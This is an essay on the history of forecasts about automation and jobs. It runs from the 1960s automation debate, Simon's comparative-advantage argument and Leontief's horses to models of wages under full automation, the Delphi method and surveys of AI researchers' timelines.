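Consumer innovations took 20 years on average and industrial ones 34. Twenty cases over three periods is a small sample, and Bell had complained that such comparisons leave out inventions that have yet to succeed, such as cheap atomic power. In a second study, the economist Edwin Mansfield examined 12 innovations in four industries and found only a slight and unclear tendency towards faster spread. These innovations took about 14 years to go from invention to first use, and another one to 15 years to reach half the firms in their industry.

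The Commission concluded that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use and another five to have a large economic effect. It inferred that most technologies that would matter by 1975 were already in commercial development. This was a good forecast. Intel introduced the most important new technology, the microprocessor, in 1971, and it had changed little in the wider economy by 1975. Bell had gone further in his rejoinder to Michael, saying that no technology still unknown was likely to be important before 1985. That is harder to defend, since millions of personal computers were in use by then, although economists were still looking for their effect on productivity.

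### The aggregate-demand argument

If machines were not to blame for high unemployment, the economists needed another cause. They found it in aggregate demand, the total spending on goods and services. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output in a year. If output per hour then rises by 3 percent, 97 people can produce the same 100 units, and three lose their jobs unless sales increase. If two more people also start looking for work, employers must sell about 105 units to have a use for all 102. A shorter working year reduces the required growth, because each person then produces less. The rule for a constant unemployment rate is:

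*required growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − yearly fall in hours per worker*

The Commission estimated that productivity in the private economy had grown by about 3 percent a year since 1947, and it expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 percent a year as baby boomers reached working age. These rates add up to 4.9 percent, or about 4.5 percent after subtracting the annual fall in working hours of 0.3 to 0.4 percent. The Commission's own calculation used 2.8 percent for productivity because it included government employees, whose measured productivity hardly rises. It concluded that output had to grow by more than 4 percent a year.

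The American economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent for long. At that rate unemployment would have risen by about 0.8 percentage points a year, or some 600,000 people in a labour force of 74 million. Unemployment had risen in a similar way, though more slowly, between 1953 and 1960, when output grew by only 2.4 percent a year. The Commission calculated that another 0.4 points of growth would have kept it steady. The shortfall was that small only because productivity had also grown slowly.

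The rule is arithmetic and holds whatever causes unemployment. To use it against the alarmists, economists also had to claim that government could raise spending by cutting taxes or buying more itself, and that firms would meet the extra demand by hiring. If machines could have supplied all the extra output, productivity would have risen as fast as sales and employment would not have changed. The Ad Hoc Committee believed the economy was approaching that point.

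The claims could soon be checked against the unemployment rate, which was 5.4 percent when Congress cut taxes in early 1964, 5.1 percent when the law creating the Commission passed, and about 4 percent when the members finished their report. In 1965 unemployment fell most among people with the least schooling, from 7.6 to 5.9 percent for those with eight years of school or less, compared with 1.5 to 1.4 percent for college graduates. The Commission explained this by comparing the labour market to a queue, with the workers employers like best at the front. A person's place depends on education, and employers hire from further down the queue when total demand rises.

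The fall in unemployment was strong evidence against the "structural" theory, which held that the unemployed lacked the skills modern industry needed and that more spending would not help them. It did not show that the tax cut alone had worked, because spending on the Vietnam war was rising too. Michael had asked whether the United States could have full employment without a war, and Bell had replied that West Germany, Japan and several other countries had managed it for ten years. The fall in unemployment also could not show what more capable machines would do. A retrospective in The American Interest puts the number of computers in the United States in the mid-1960s at only about 16,000. Heilbroner still foresaw long-range unemployment in a 1966 review, and Simon replied in The New York Review of Books.

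The Commission considered economic growth only a partial remedy. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work", it wrote, but it recommended that the government employ people who could not find other jobs and guarantee a minimum family income. These recommendations were a milder version of the Ad Hoc Committee's proposal, but the Commission did not accept the committee's forecast. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, while two industrialists thought it contained too little about the benefits of technology.

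### The job projections and what happened

At the Commission's request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected employment for 1975. The bureau estimated how many people each industry would need and how many would work in each occupation, then adjusted past trends for technologies its analysts could already identify. It projected that 88.7 million people would be employed, 18.3 million more than in 1964, with the fastest growth in professional and technical jobs. It expected demand for unskilled labourers to stay about level and farm employment to fall by more than 900,000.

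Neal Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, later compared the bureau's projections with the outcome, measuring both from 1960.

| Occupation group | Projected change, 1960–75 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| All employment | +33% | +31% |
| Professional and technical | +73% | +73% |
| Managers | +28% | +27% |
| Clerical | +51% | +57% |
| Sales | +34% | +31% |
| Service | +53% | +47% |
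| Skilled crafts | +33% | +30% |
| Machine operators and labourers | +18% | +11% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | −38% | −43% |

The match is impressive, though the bureau already knew what had happened in the first four of the fifteen years. The clerical row is the most informative because computers spread first in offices, yet clerical jobs grew faster than projected. The bureau did less well on individual occupations. Of the 76 that Rosenthal could check, it had the direction right for 64, but its employment figures were wrong by 21 percent on average. Eleven of the 12 misses were occupations that it expected to grow but that shrank, which suggests that its analysts were too reluctant to predict decline even when they took technology into account.

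The accurate total also hid two large errors. The bureau had assumed 3 percent unemployment in 1975, which implies fewer than 3 million people out of work in a labour force of about 91 million. Unemployment did fall as low as 3.4 percent during the Vietnam war, but it averaged 8.5 percent in 1975, when nearly 8 million people were unemployed in a labour force of almost 94 million. The labour force was also larger than the bureau had expected. In *How accurate were projections of the 1980 labor force?*, Fullerton (1982) notes that earlier evaluations had found the same error in the projections for 1970 and 1975, which included too many men and too few women. The extra workers and the extra unemployment largely cancelled out, so the number of jobs was only 3 percent below the projection. In *An evaluation of BLS' projections of 1980 industry employment*, Tschetter (1984) found that errors about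 the labour force and unemployment also offset each other in the projections for 1980.

High unemployment had returned, but without the surge in productivity that the alarmists had predicted. Output per hour in American nonfarm business had grown by nearly 3 percent a year since the war, but its growth slowed to little more than 1 percent a year between 1973 and 1979. The Commission did not foresee this slowdown either. It had expected productivity to keep growing at about its postwar rate and perhaps to accelerate later. By the Commission's own rule, slower productivity growth should have made full employment easier to reach, because output did not have to grow as fast.

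The Commission had written that any future rise in unemployment would be the fault of public policy, and Bell had told Michael that full employment was "no problem" for a government willing to use its fiscal powers. In the 1970s, oil prices, inflation and unemployment rose together, and governments that spent more to create jobs risked making inflation worse. The economists had been right that automation was not causing mass unemployment, but they had been too confident that they knew how to prevent unemployment.

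According to The American Interest, automation began to strongly affect factory jobs only after the recession of 1973–74, when the public had largely stopped arguing about it. Pay then rose most for workers at the top and bottom of the skill range, while those in the middle, whose tasks were easier to automate, fell behind. Michael's word "disrupt" describes this better than the Ad Hoc Committee's forecast of a permanent jobless class.

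## Comparative advantage and the forecast that people would keep working

Bell and the National Commission expected people to stay employed partly because they thought computers would spread slowly. Herbert Simon also expected people to stay employed, even though he predicted that machines would soon be able to do every job in a company. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), he called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative.

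Bell explained to readers of The New York Review of Books that Simon was radical in believing that computers would come to make decisions and solve problems, but conservative about the economic effects. Simon thought that demand would sustain the total number of jobs and that comparative advantage would decide which of them people did. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than others would, even if they are worse at everything. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still does better to operate and pay someone else to type.

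### The corporation of 1985

Simon had worked this out in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which looked ahead to 1985. The economist Richard Langlois quotes it at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002). Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function of an organisation. He added that this forecast of feasibility "says nothing of how we shall use them". The summary of RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) similarly states that once programmers had solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility than on economics.

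Simon illustrated comparative advantage with invented numbers. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, companies would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers per thousand staff, even though computers would be better at both jobs. By the same reasoning, computers would make investment decisions while executives handled employees' grievances.

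He expected people to keep their greatest advantage in three abilities: using the brain as a flexible problem-solver, using the senses and hands flexibly, and using the legs, "on rough terrain as well as smooth", to take the brain, senses and hands wherever they were needed. He thought the brain would be the easiest to match. He would have been surprised if computers had not duplicated its problem-solving within ten years, but he expected eyes, hands and legs to take much longer.

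A machine can also do without such flexibility if someone simplifies its surroundings. Langlois gives the example of railways, where companies laid tracks because locomotives cannot cross rough country. In an office, the equivalent is a telephone system that asks callers for a first and last name because its software could not understand a request for a physics professor called Smith or something similar. People would be needed where nobody could simplify the surroundings cheaply.

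Simon therefore expected factory and clerical work to shrink. The people who remained would do small jobs not worth automating, maintain the machines, deal with the unexpected, design products and organisations, or provide personal services. Over time more of them would move into design, management and services, though managers would spend less time supervising. He was confident that a larger share of the workforce would deal with people face to face, but he was much less sure which occupations they would have, writing "Perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

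### How the essay held up

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane thought that Simon would have won any prize for predicting the future of work. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), they reported that more than half of employed American adults had blue-collar or clerical jobs in 1970, and less than 40 percent did by the early 2000s. Mortgage underwriters had made a good living deciding on loan applications, but software took over almost all of that work, much as Simon had expected for investment decisions. Total employment still grew by 56 million, or 70 percent, between 1969 and 1999, according to their *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005).

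Employment grew at both ends of the pay scale, among managers, doctors and engineers and also among janitors, security guards and cafeteria workers, whose jobs depend on the eyes, hands and legs that Simon thought hard to replace. His illustration did not hold for stenographers, because dictating machines and word processors nearly eliminated their jobs, but he had never offered it as a forecast.

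Computers caused only part of the shift he predicted. Levy and Murnane point out that work simple enough to reduce to rules is also easy to send abroad, so trade and computers were removing many of the same jobs. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2*, the notes for a course built around Simon's essay, adds that employment moves towards services in every industrial economy. Productivity rises more slowly in services, and people spend more of their income on them as they get richer, so much of the shift could have been predicted without knowing anything about computers.

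The essay also succeeded without a real test of Simon's main argument, that people would keep working even when machines could do everything. In 1985 machines were far from able to do everything, and most people held jobs that no computer could do at any price. The course notes call the essay "remarkably prescient" about occupations and a little too optimistic about what computers would soon do. That optimism mattered because the argument could be tested only under full automation.

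Langlois looked back after 42 years and found machines still far from human skill in perception and movement. He thought that whether they had duplicated human problem-solving depended on what one counted. He expected machines to remain "idiots-savants", very good at narrow tasks, for economic rather than technical reasons. Narrow machines pay for themselves when production runs are long, and changing a machine's surroundings usually costs less than building a machine that can adapt. Dell's automated ordering system let customers choose among many processors and disk drives but could not supply anything that was not on the menu. Langlois expected people to keep handling the requests that nobody had foreseen.

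Language models have weakened this argument. A single model can translate, write software and summarise a contract. Developers spread the high cost of training it over millions of users, so a general machine can now be cheaper than many narrow ones. Levy and Murnane had named two tasks, writing a legal brief and turning left across traffic, for which nobody could spell out the rules. Language models now draft briefs and driverless taxis make left turns in several American cities, because engineers train both on examples instead of spelling out the rules. Simon's dates were decades too early, but his order of difficulty looks better in 2026 than it did in 2002, because computers have advanced faster in office work than in plumbing or housework.

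### What an hour of work is worth

The question of what comparative advantage guarantees becomes more urgent as machines improve. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or make 50 repairs, while a person can write one report or make two repairs. The machine is faster at both. But in the time each needs for one repair, the machine could write two reports and the person only half of one, so the person should do the repairs.

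Suppose any company can rent as many of these machines as it likes for $10 an hour. It will then pay a person no more than a machine would cost to do the same work.

| Task | Machine, per hour | Person, per hour | Machine time that replaces one hour of the person's work | Cost of that machine time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 1 | 36 seconds | $0.10 |
| Repairs | 50 | 2 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | $0.40 |

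The person's hour is therefore worth at most $0.40. In general:

*highest possible wage = hourly rent of the machine × (person's output ÷ machine's output), in the task where that ratio is largest*

Comparative advantage determines which job the person should do, but the wage also depends on the computer's rent. In 1960 IBM charged about $63,500 a month for its 7090 computer, or some $360 for each hour of an ordinary working month. If that computer had been able to take dictation a hundred times faster than a stenographer, the stenographer's hour would still have been worth up to $3.60, more than the average American worker's hourly wage of a little over $2. If the computer had rented for $10 an hour, the stenographer's hour would have been worth at most ten cents.

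A wage of $0.40 an hour is less bad than it sounds if everything else becomes cheap too. At the machine's cost, a report sells for $0.10 and a repair for $0.20, so an hour's pay buys four reports or two repairs, at least as much as the person could have produced alone. But if a repair sold for $20 before machines could do it, the same person used to earn $40 an hour. Someone who spent most of that on rent and food is much worse off at $0.40, unless machines have made housing and food cheaper by a similar amount, and machines can't add land in the middle of a city.

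The limit also depends on a plentiful supply of machines. If there are only a few and customers will pay $5 for a report, each machine earns $500 an hour writing reports, and its owner will not rent it out for less. A person who spends an hour taking over some of a machine's repairs frees it to write four more reports, so that hour is worth $20. The limit does not apply where customers want a human being, as they may in a priest or a football player, because no amount of machine time can replace that work. Simon's expectation that people would move into personal services is most likely to hold for jobs of this kind.

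### Leontief's horses

American horses were workers whose labour came to be worth less than the cost of keeping them. Wassily Leontief described this in "Primer for the Great Society", his review of the National Commission's report, published in The New York Review of Books in December 1966. Seven years later he won the Nobel prize in economics for his method of tracing how industries supply one another.

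The number of horses in the United States rose until 1910, when it reached about 20 million. Their working conditions also improved. Farm animals' working hours fell from 1,846 a year in 1890 to 1,638 in 1920, and the supply of oats per horse grew. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced horses. According to a passage by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as the railway and the telegraph arrived, but only three million horses remained by 1960.

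Leontief imagined a National (Horse) Commission reporting in 1907. Its staff would have extended the rising trend and calculated how much demand had to grow to keep every horse in work. Ten years later, it would have recommended tax cuts and more public spending. In official figures, output per horse would have soared because farms were producing more with fewer horses. The horses would therefore have asked for more oats, which would only have hastened the loss of their jobs. Leontief wrote that "no amount of deficit spending" could have saved those jobs.

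The horses' story shows that workers who have survived many new technologies may not survive the next one. It also shows that rising output per worker does not protect workers, and that more total spending does not help them if a cheaper substitute can meet all the extra demand. The Commission's argument had relied on firms hiring people when sales rose. Comparative advantage still held for horses. Some found the work they were relatively best at, and Leontief noted that racetracks employed more of them than ever. But for most horses, an hour of pulling was worth less than the feed and stabling it cost.

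The analogy does not show that the same thing will happen to people, or when. Horses mainly sold muscle power, which a single kind of engine could replace. People can learn new occupations, and they are also the customers. Farmers stopped breeding horses they no longer needed, but the number of people does not depend on employers' demand. Leontief himself wrote that people "under no circumstances would be allowed" to suffer the horses' fate, because they have votes. But in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that the role of people as the most important factor in production would shrink as the horses' role in farming had. He gave no date for this in that passage.

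His remark about ownership has held up best. He observed that a horse that owned shares or valuable land would have prospered long after every draft animal had lost its job. He therefore thought the Commission should have asked how income would be divided between people who work for wages and people who own machines, land and other resources, rather than whether spending would keep up with what the economy could produce. He also thought that one of the report's own proposals, a guaranteed minimum income, could by itself offset any fall in labour's share if the government took it seriously.

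### Heilbroner's objection and the $28,000 family

Robert Heilbroner, who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, attacked Simon's confidence about demand. Simon had forecast that the average American family income would be about $28,000 after 2000, in 1966 dollars. Heilbroner's review, quoted in *Automation Anxiety* (Akst 2013), extended the forecast to $56,000 by 2025, $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 after a century. Heilbroner thought that unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium", people would run out of things to buy long before then.

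Simon replied in The New York Review of Books that he had great respect for people's ability to think of reasonable ways to spend $112,000 "without vomiting", given a little warning. He asked whether Heilbroner would have trouble with $14,000 a year, the average Simon expected for 1986, or with $28,000 in 2006. He wrote that the next generation's problems would be problems of scarcity.

Americans had far less to spend than either man assumed. Consumer prices rose about 6.2 times between 1966 and 2006, so Simon's $28,000 equals about $174,000 in 2006 dollars. The Census Bureau put the average family income in 2006 at about $77,000 and the median at about $58,000. In 1966 dollars, the average was roughly $12,400, less than Simon had forecast for 1986.

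The error came from assuming too high a growth rate. Heilbroner described Simon's assumption as 3 percent a year, but an income that doubles every twenty years is growing at 3.5 percent. American output per person grew at a little over 2 percent a year between 1966 and 2006. Akst blames the stagnation of middle-class incomes, which nobody at the time foresaw. Stagnation explains the low median, but even the average was less than half of Simon's figure. The Census figure somewhat overstates the shortfall, because families had become smaller and it leaves out benefits such as employers' health insurance.

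Simon was right that people would find ways to spend what they had. In his reply in The New York Review of Books, Heilbroner predicted that consumption would reach a ceiling in 50 to 75 years, between 2016 and 2041. Ten years into that period, American consumers show no sign of reaching it.

Heilbroner's reply also contains a better argument, which does not depend on a ceiling. Workers who left farms and factories had found jobs in services, he wrote, partly because richer people wanted more services and partly because labour-saving machines had been slow to enter them. He guessed that machines would eventually displace people there as effectively as they had on farms. Some workers might move to still newer services, but he expected the rest to need public jobs, shorter hours or earlier retirement. Services went on absorbing workers for sixty years. Simon's letter had relied on a similar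 record, half a century of rapid technical change that ended with unemployment below 4 percent, but the horses in Leontief's comparison had also stayed in work until 1910.

### Wages when machines can do all the work

A central question in recent economic models of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is whether displaced workers will always be able to find other work. AGI in these models usually means AI that can do every task people can. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. Machines take over the simple tasks first, then increasingly complex ones. Once machines can do a task, they and people are interchangeable in it. The tasks also depend on one another, so a shortage of any one limits total output.

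Automation then lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while investment in more machines raises them by making human work scarcer relative to machine work, and so more valuable. If there are always enough tasks too complex for the machines of the day, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be and machines reach it, wages collapse to the price of having a machine do the same work, as in the repair example. Wages can start falling earlier if automation outpaces investment. Resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land, can make the fall worse. Automating research can soften it by raising the returns to both labour and capital.

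Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning had reached a more optimistic result in *Robot Arithmetic* (2019). They showed that new technology raises the average wage if machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods, labour is the only input in fixed supply, markets are competitive, and the interest rate stays the same. A constant interest rate is doubtful under full automation, because machines that can do everything may give investors a permanently higher return, which can come at the expense of wages. Labour is also not the only input in fixed supply, since land is too.

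Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work and that its supply keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. Energy production is plausibly bottleneck work, while live theatre is plausibly supplementary. In the long run, the economy automates all the bottleneck work and may leave some of the supplementary work to people. Their wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what they do.

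Output in this economy depends on the sum of computing power and human work, measured in the same units. Suppose all human workers together can do as much as one unit of computing power. With one unit of computing power, people produce half of everything. With 99 units they produce 1 percent, and with 999 they produce a tenth of 1 percent. Their pay need not fall as computing power grows, but labour's share of income approaches zero and the owners of the computers receive nearly all the rest. A family that owned no share of the computers would have to live on a wage that no longer rose with the economy, or on tax revenue the government passed on.

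## Asking experts: Delphi panels and surveys of AI researchers

Economic models of full automation describe what would happen to wages but not when, so forecasters who want a date have often asked experts. A single expert can be badly wrong, as Simon was about the timing of computer chess, and experts who meet as a committee tend to follow whoever talks the most. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to deal with both problems.

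*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the procedure: anonymous answers, repeated rounds with feedback, and the use of a statistic of the final answers, usually the median, as the group's opinion. The median is a safer choice than one expert picked at random, because it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the answers. If the truth lies above the median, for example, everyone who answered below the median is further away. The median can still be far from the truth, since the whole group may be wrong.

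### RAND's 1964 study

The Delphi method became widely known through *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which used it to look ten to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. The largest groups were engineers (20), physical scientists (17), mathematicians and logicians (14) and economists (12). The science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke took part, as did Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation.

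Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. In the first, the science panel listed inventions that the world needed and could have within fifty years, which gave 49 items. In the second, each panelist divided 100 percent among several future periods to show when each item was likely to happen. From these probabilities, Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which the panelist thought the item had an even chance of having happened. Someone who put 20 percent on the years up to 1975 and 30 percent on 1975 to 1985 had a "50 percent year" of 1985. In the last two rounds, panelists saw the majority view and the reasons dissenters had given, and could change their answers.

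One of the 49 items was chemical control over heredity.

| Questionnaire | What the panel saw | Median | Quartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | "Chemical control over heredity" | 1993 | 1982–2033 |
| Third | A narrower wording, about hereditary defects, and a note that the panel agreed it would happen but not when | 2000 | 1989–2015 |
| Fourth | The majority's date and the minority's reasons for a later one | 2000 | 1990–2010 |

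The minority argued that doctors would have to treat the developing embryo, which they could not reach in the womb, so they would first have to learn to grow embryos outside it. This seems to have convinced few of the others, since the range of estimates narrowed and the median did not change. The others were right, because doctors later treated inherited diseases by altering cells they had taken from patients after birth. American doctors gave the first approved gene therapy of this kind in 1990, to a child with an inherited immune disorder, and French doctors reported the first clear success in 2000, in infants with a related disease.

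Answers to an item about machine intelligence also converged, but they became less accurate. The automation panel first considered when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and its upper quartile was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this item with one about a machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the third round, the median was 1995, with a quartile range of 1985 to 2025. For the last round, they added that "understands" only meant that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the range shrank to 1984–2000. No machine came close by 2000. In 2023, a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard test and measured an IQ of 155. That year was within the panel's third-round range but outside its final one.

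Across all the repeated questions, the final quartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original. Clearer wording caused some of that narrowing, and changes in who answered may have contributed. The automation panel returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in the four rounds, and only 15 percent of the people who took part answered all four.

The ranges were also wider for more distant events. On average, a range spanned about as many years as remained until the median date, and a third of it lay before the median. For an event expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, that gives a range from 1988 to 2024. Gordon and Helmer also found that the date by which people were 90 percent sure of an event was typically 1.8 times as far away as the date by which they were 50 percent sure.

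### What the automation panel expected

Gordon and Helmer ranked the automation panel's 25 items by median date but showed many medians only as marks on a chart. Where the table gives a span without quartiles for an item, the median lay within that span, judging by the items ranked next to it.

| Forecast | Median (quartile range) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Shops linked to banks to check credit and record sales | 1974–79 | Electronic card checks began in 1973 and shop terminals became common in the 1980s |
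| Automated search of legal information | 1974–79 | The Lexis service opened to lawyers in 1973 |
| Automation of offices and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–79 | Did not happen; American clerical employment grew |
| Machine translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Free but clumsy from 1997, usually fluent after 2016 |
| Widespread automatic decisions by management in industrial and national planning | 1979 (1977–97) | Software took over routine decisions such as mortgage approvals, but not national planning |
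| Widespread robot services, including household robots | 1979–90 | Robot vacuum cleaners from 2002, but no general household robot in wide use |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | 2023 on verbal questions |
| Newspapers sent electronically and printed at home | 1990–2010 | Newspapers reached homes over the web in the 1990s, but people read them on screens |
| Direct link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) | Implants have let paralysed people control computers since 2004, but have not made anyone more intelligent |

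The panel's dates were good for storing, finding and sending information, which computers of 1964 could already do on a small scale. They were 30 or 40 years too early for tasks that required understanding language. Dostert and Simon had made the same mistake, and asking more people did not correct it. The forecast about offices failed for a different reason. Computers spread through offices on schedule, but the panel assumed that clerical jobs would be lost because machines could do clerical work.

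Gordon and Helmer made some forecasts vaguer when they summarized the results. Open Philanthropy found the phrase "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" too vague to grade. That phrase comes from a summary chapter on the world of 2000, but the questionnaire had specified a test and a score.

Almost all the automation panel thought that unemployment from automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, though the majority thought governments could prevent the worst of it. The panel rated ten remedies for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood of adoption. New kinds of jobs and retraining ranked near the top, and laws to protect household and service jobs from automation ranked last. The three ratings were highly correlated, so the panel mostly expected governments to do what it thought they should. Gordon and Helmer saw a greater danger than most of their respondents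 did, and wrote that only "the very ablest people" might be needed to run an automated economy. The Triple Revolution memorandum had argued something similar six months earlier. One respondent disagreed entirely, commenting that the level of technology had no relation to the level of employment.

RAND returned to the study in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020). Bauman wrote that many of the predictions had come true, including artificial organs, oral contraception and machine translation. She also listed misses, such as control over gravity and a world population of 8 billion in 2100, when it had already reached 7.8 billion. Her short review mostly checks whether something happened, not when, so machine translation counts as a success even though it was decades late. Oral contraception was hardly a prediction, because American doctors had been prescribing the pill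 since 1960. The population forecasts were the easiest to grade. The panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below a simple continuation of the trend, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion.

### Sackman's attack and the case for the defence

By the early 1970s companies and governments had run hundreds of Delphi studies. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, Harold Sackman reviewed about 150 of them and advised institutions to stop using the method until someone had validated it.

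Sackman complained that organisers rarely said what made someone an expert, and he doubted that expertise mattered. In a Canadian study of future communication services in the home, 25 housewives and 26 experts gave much the same forecasts. Sackman also asked his graduate students to rank the items from the 1964 study by expected date. Their rankings typically had a correlation of about 0.70 with those of RAND's experts, where 1 would mean an identical order. He admitted that this was only a classroom exercise. The students answered about six years later, when they knew more, and he had not shuffled the items.

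Sackman also thought the questions too vague to have right answers. A single sentence about "automatic decision-making" left each respondent to imagine a different event. Gordon and Helmer had already conceded that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous. Respondents also answered quickly. When Sackman took part in a Delphi study with 207 questions, he timed himself and spent 19 seconds on each.

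Sackman's most serious charge was that the feedback produced the consensus. In a dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move, and people give very different estimates of how far. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif found that people soon agreed when they heard one another's estimates. Sackman saw the same process in Delphi, where each respondent learns the group's median and then answers again.

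Another experiment from the 1930s shows how strongly supplied figures can affect forecasts. Douglas McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the American Communist Party for the following year. Without any information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. People who had seen the correct past figures mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000. When McGregor gave people figures five times too high, their answers were again tightly bunched, between 160,000 and 180,000. Forecasts may therefore fall in a narrow range simply because everyone has seen the same number.

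Gordon and Helmer had already defended Delphi ten years earlier. Governments plan schools, cities and weapons decades ahead, so somebody has to guess what the world will be like. They argued that most objections to Delphi apply "with even greater force" to guesses that nobody has collected systematically or explained. They answered the objection about suggestion by saying that a dissenter who gives good reasons can persuade the others, but admitted that they had not pressed dissenters for reasons often enough.

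Dalkey tested part of this defence by asking groups of 11 to 30 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate facts of the kind found in an almanac. Anonymous feedback improved the group's estimate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made it worse. Sackman answered that the advantage over discussion was not statistically significant, and that Dalkey had chosen the discussion leaders at random, which a sensible committee would not do. Almanac questions are also an easier test than forecasts, because some members may remember part of the answer.

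Sackman was right that agreement in a Delphi study is poor evidence of accuracy, as the IQ forecast shows. He did not show that planners had a better method, because he deliberately did not compare Delphi with trend lines, scenarios and other methods. The alternative he recommended, a questionnaire designed by trained social scientists, would have produced clearer questions but still relied on the same people's guesses.

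One respondent in 1964 objected that publishing a forecast may change the outcome, which might make an honest forecast impossible. Gordon and Helmer showed that it need not. Suppose people react to an announced probability in a way that makes the real probability 60 percent minus half the announced figure. If forecasters announce 20 percent, the real figure is 50 percent, but if they announce 40 percent, the real figure is also 40 percent. Any announced probability that equals the resulting one is a consistent forecast. Simon had published a similar argument about election predictions in 1954. In practice, forecasters seldom know enough about how people will react to calculate such a forecast.

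### From panels to polls

Surveys of AI researchers usually keep Delphi's anonymous questionnaire and report the median answer, but they drop the repeated rounds. Respondents therefore aren't pressured to conform to the group's answers, but they also can't learn from each other's reasons.

Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, ran an early survey in 1972 and published the results in *Nature* the next year. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Very few chose five or ten years. The rest divided fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The respondents were much more cautious than Simon had been, but those who chose 20 years were still wrong. Whether 50 years was a good answer depends on how close one thinks the language models of 2022 came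 to adult human intelligence.

Four decades later, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported on their survey of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of reaching a high level of general ability between 2040 and 2050, and expected them to far exceed human intelligence within another 30 years.

The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace. In 2016 and 2022, it wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and in 2023 it included a wider set of venues. Each survey had two versions of the question about full automation. One was about when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was about when they would be able to do the same for every occupation.

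| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for machines being able to do every task hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. In 2023 respondents also gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027, and the same chance that they could do every occupation by 2037.

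### Small changes in wording

In the surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people was 69 to 104 years later than the date for every task. It should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks. Both questions were about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them, so slow adoption doesn't explain the gap unless respondents misread the questions.

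The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggests that most respondents had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. Someone who builds vision software may never have considered when machines will do everything. The question about occupations also came after questions about particular jobs, which may have made respondents think of jobs that are hardest to automate.

Answers also differed depending on whether AI Impacts fixed the probability or the date. In 2016, when it asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing all tasks, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked how likely this was within 40 years, the median answer was only 30 percent, although consistent answers would have given 50 percent.

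Even the format in which people write a probability can change their answer. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they completed the phrase "1 in ...". AI Impacts asked questions in more than one way, which showed how much the answers depend on wording. A survey that uses only one wording conceals this.

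### Who chooses to answer

About five in six of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not reply. This could skew the results if opinions about AI affect who replies. Suppose a quarter of a field expects rapid progress, and 30 percent of these people answer, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The overall response rate would be 15 percent, but half of the answers would come from people who expect rapid progress. AI Impacts checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. However, such a check can compare only characteristics known for everyone invited, which do not include their opinions about AI.

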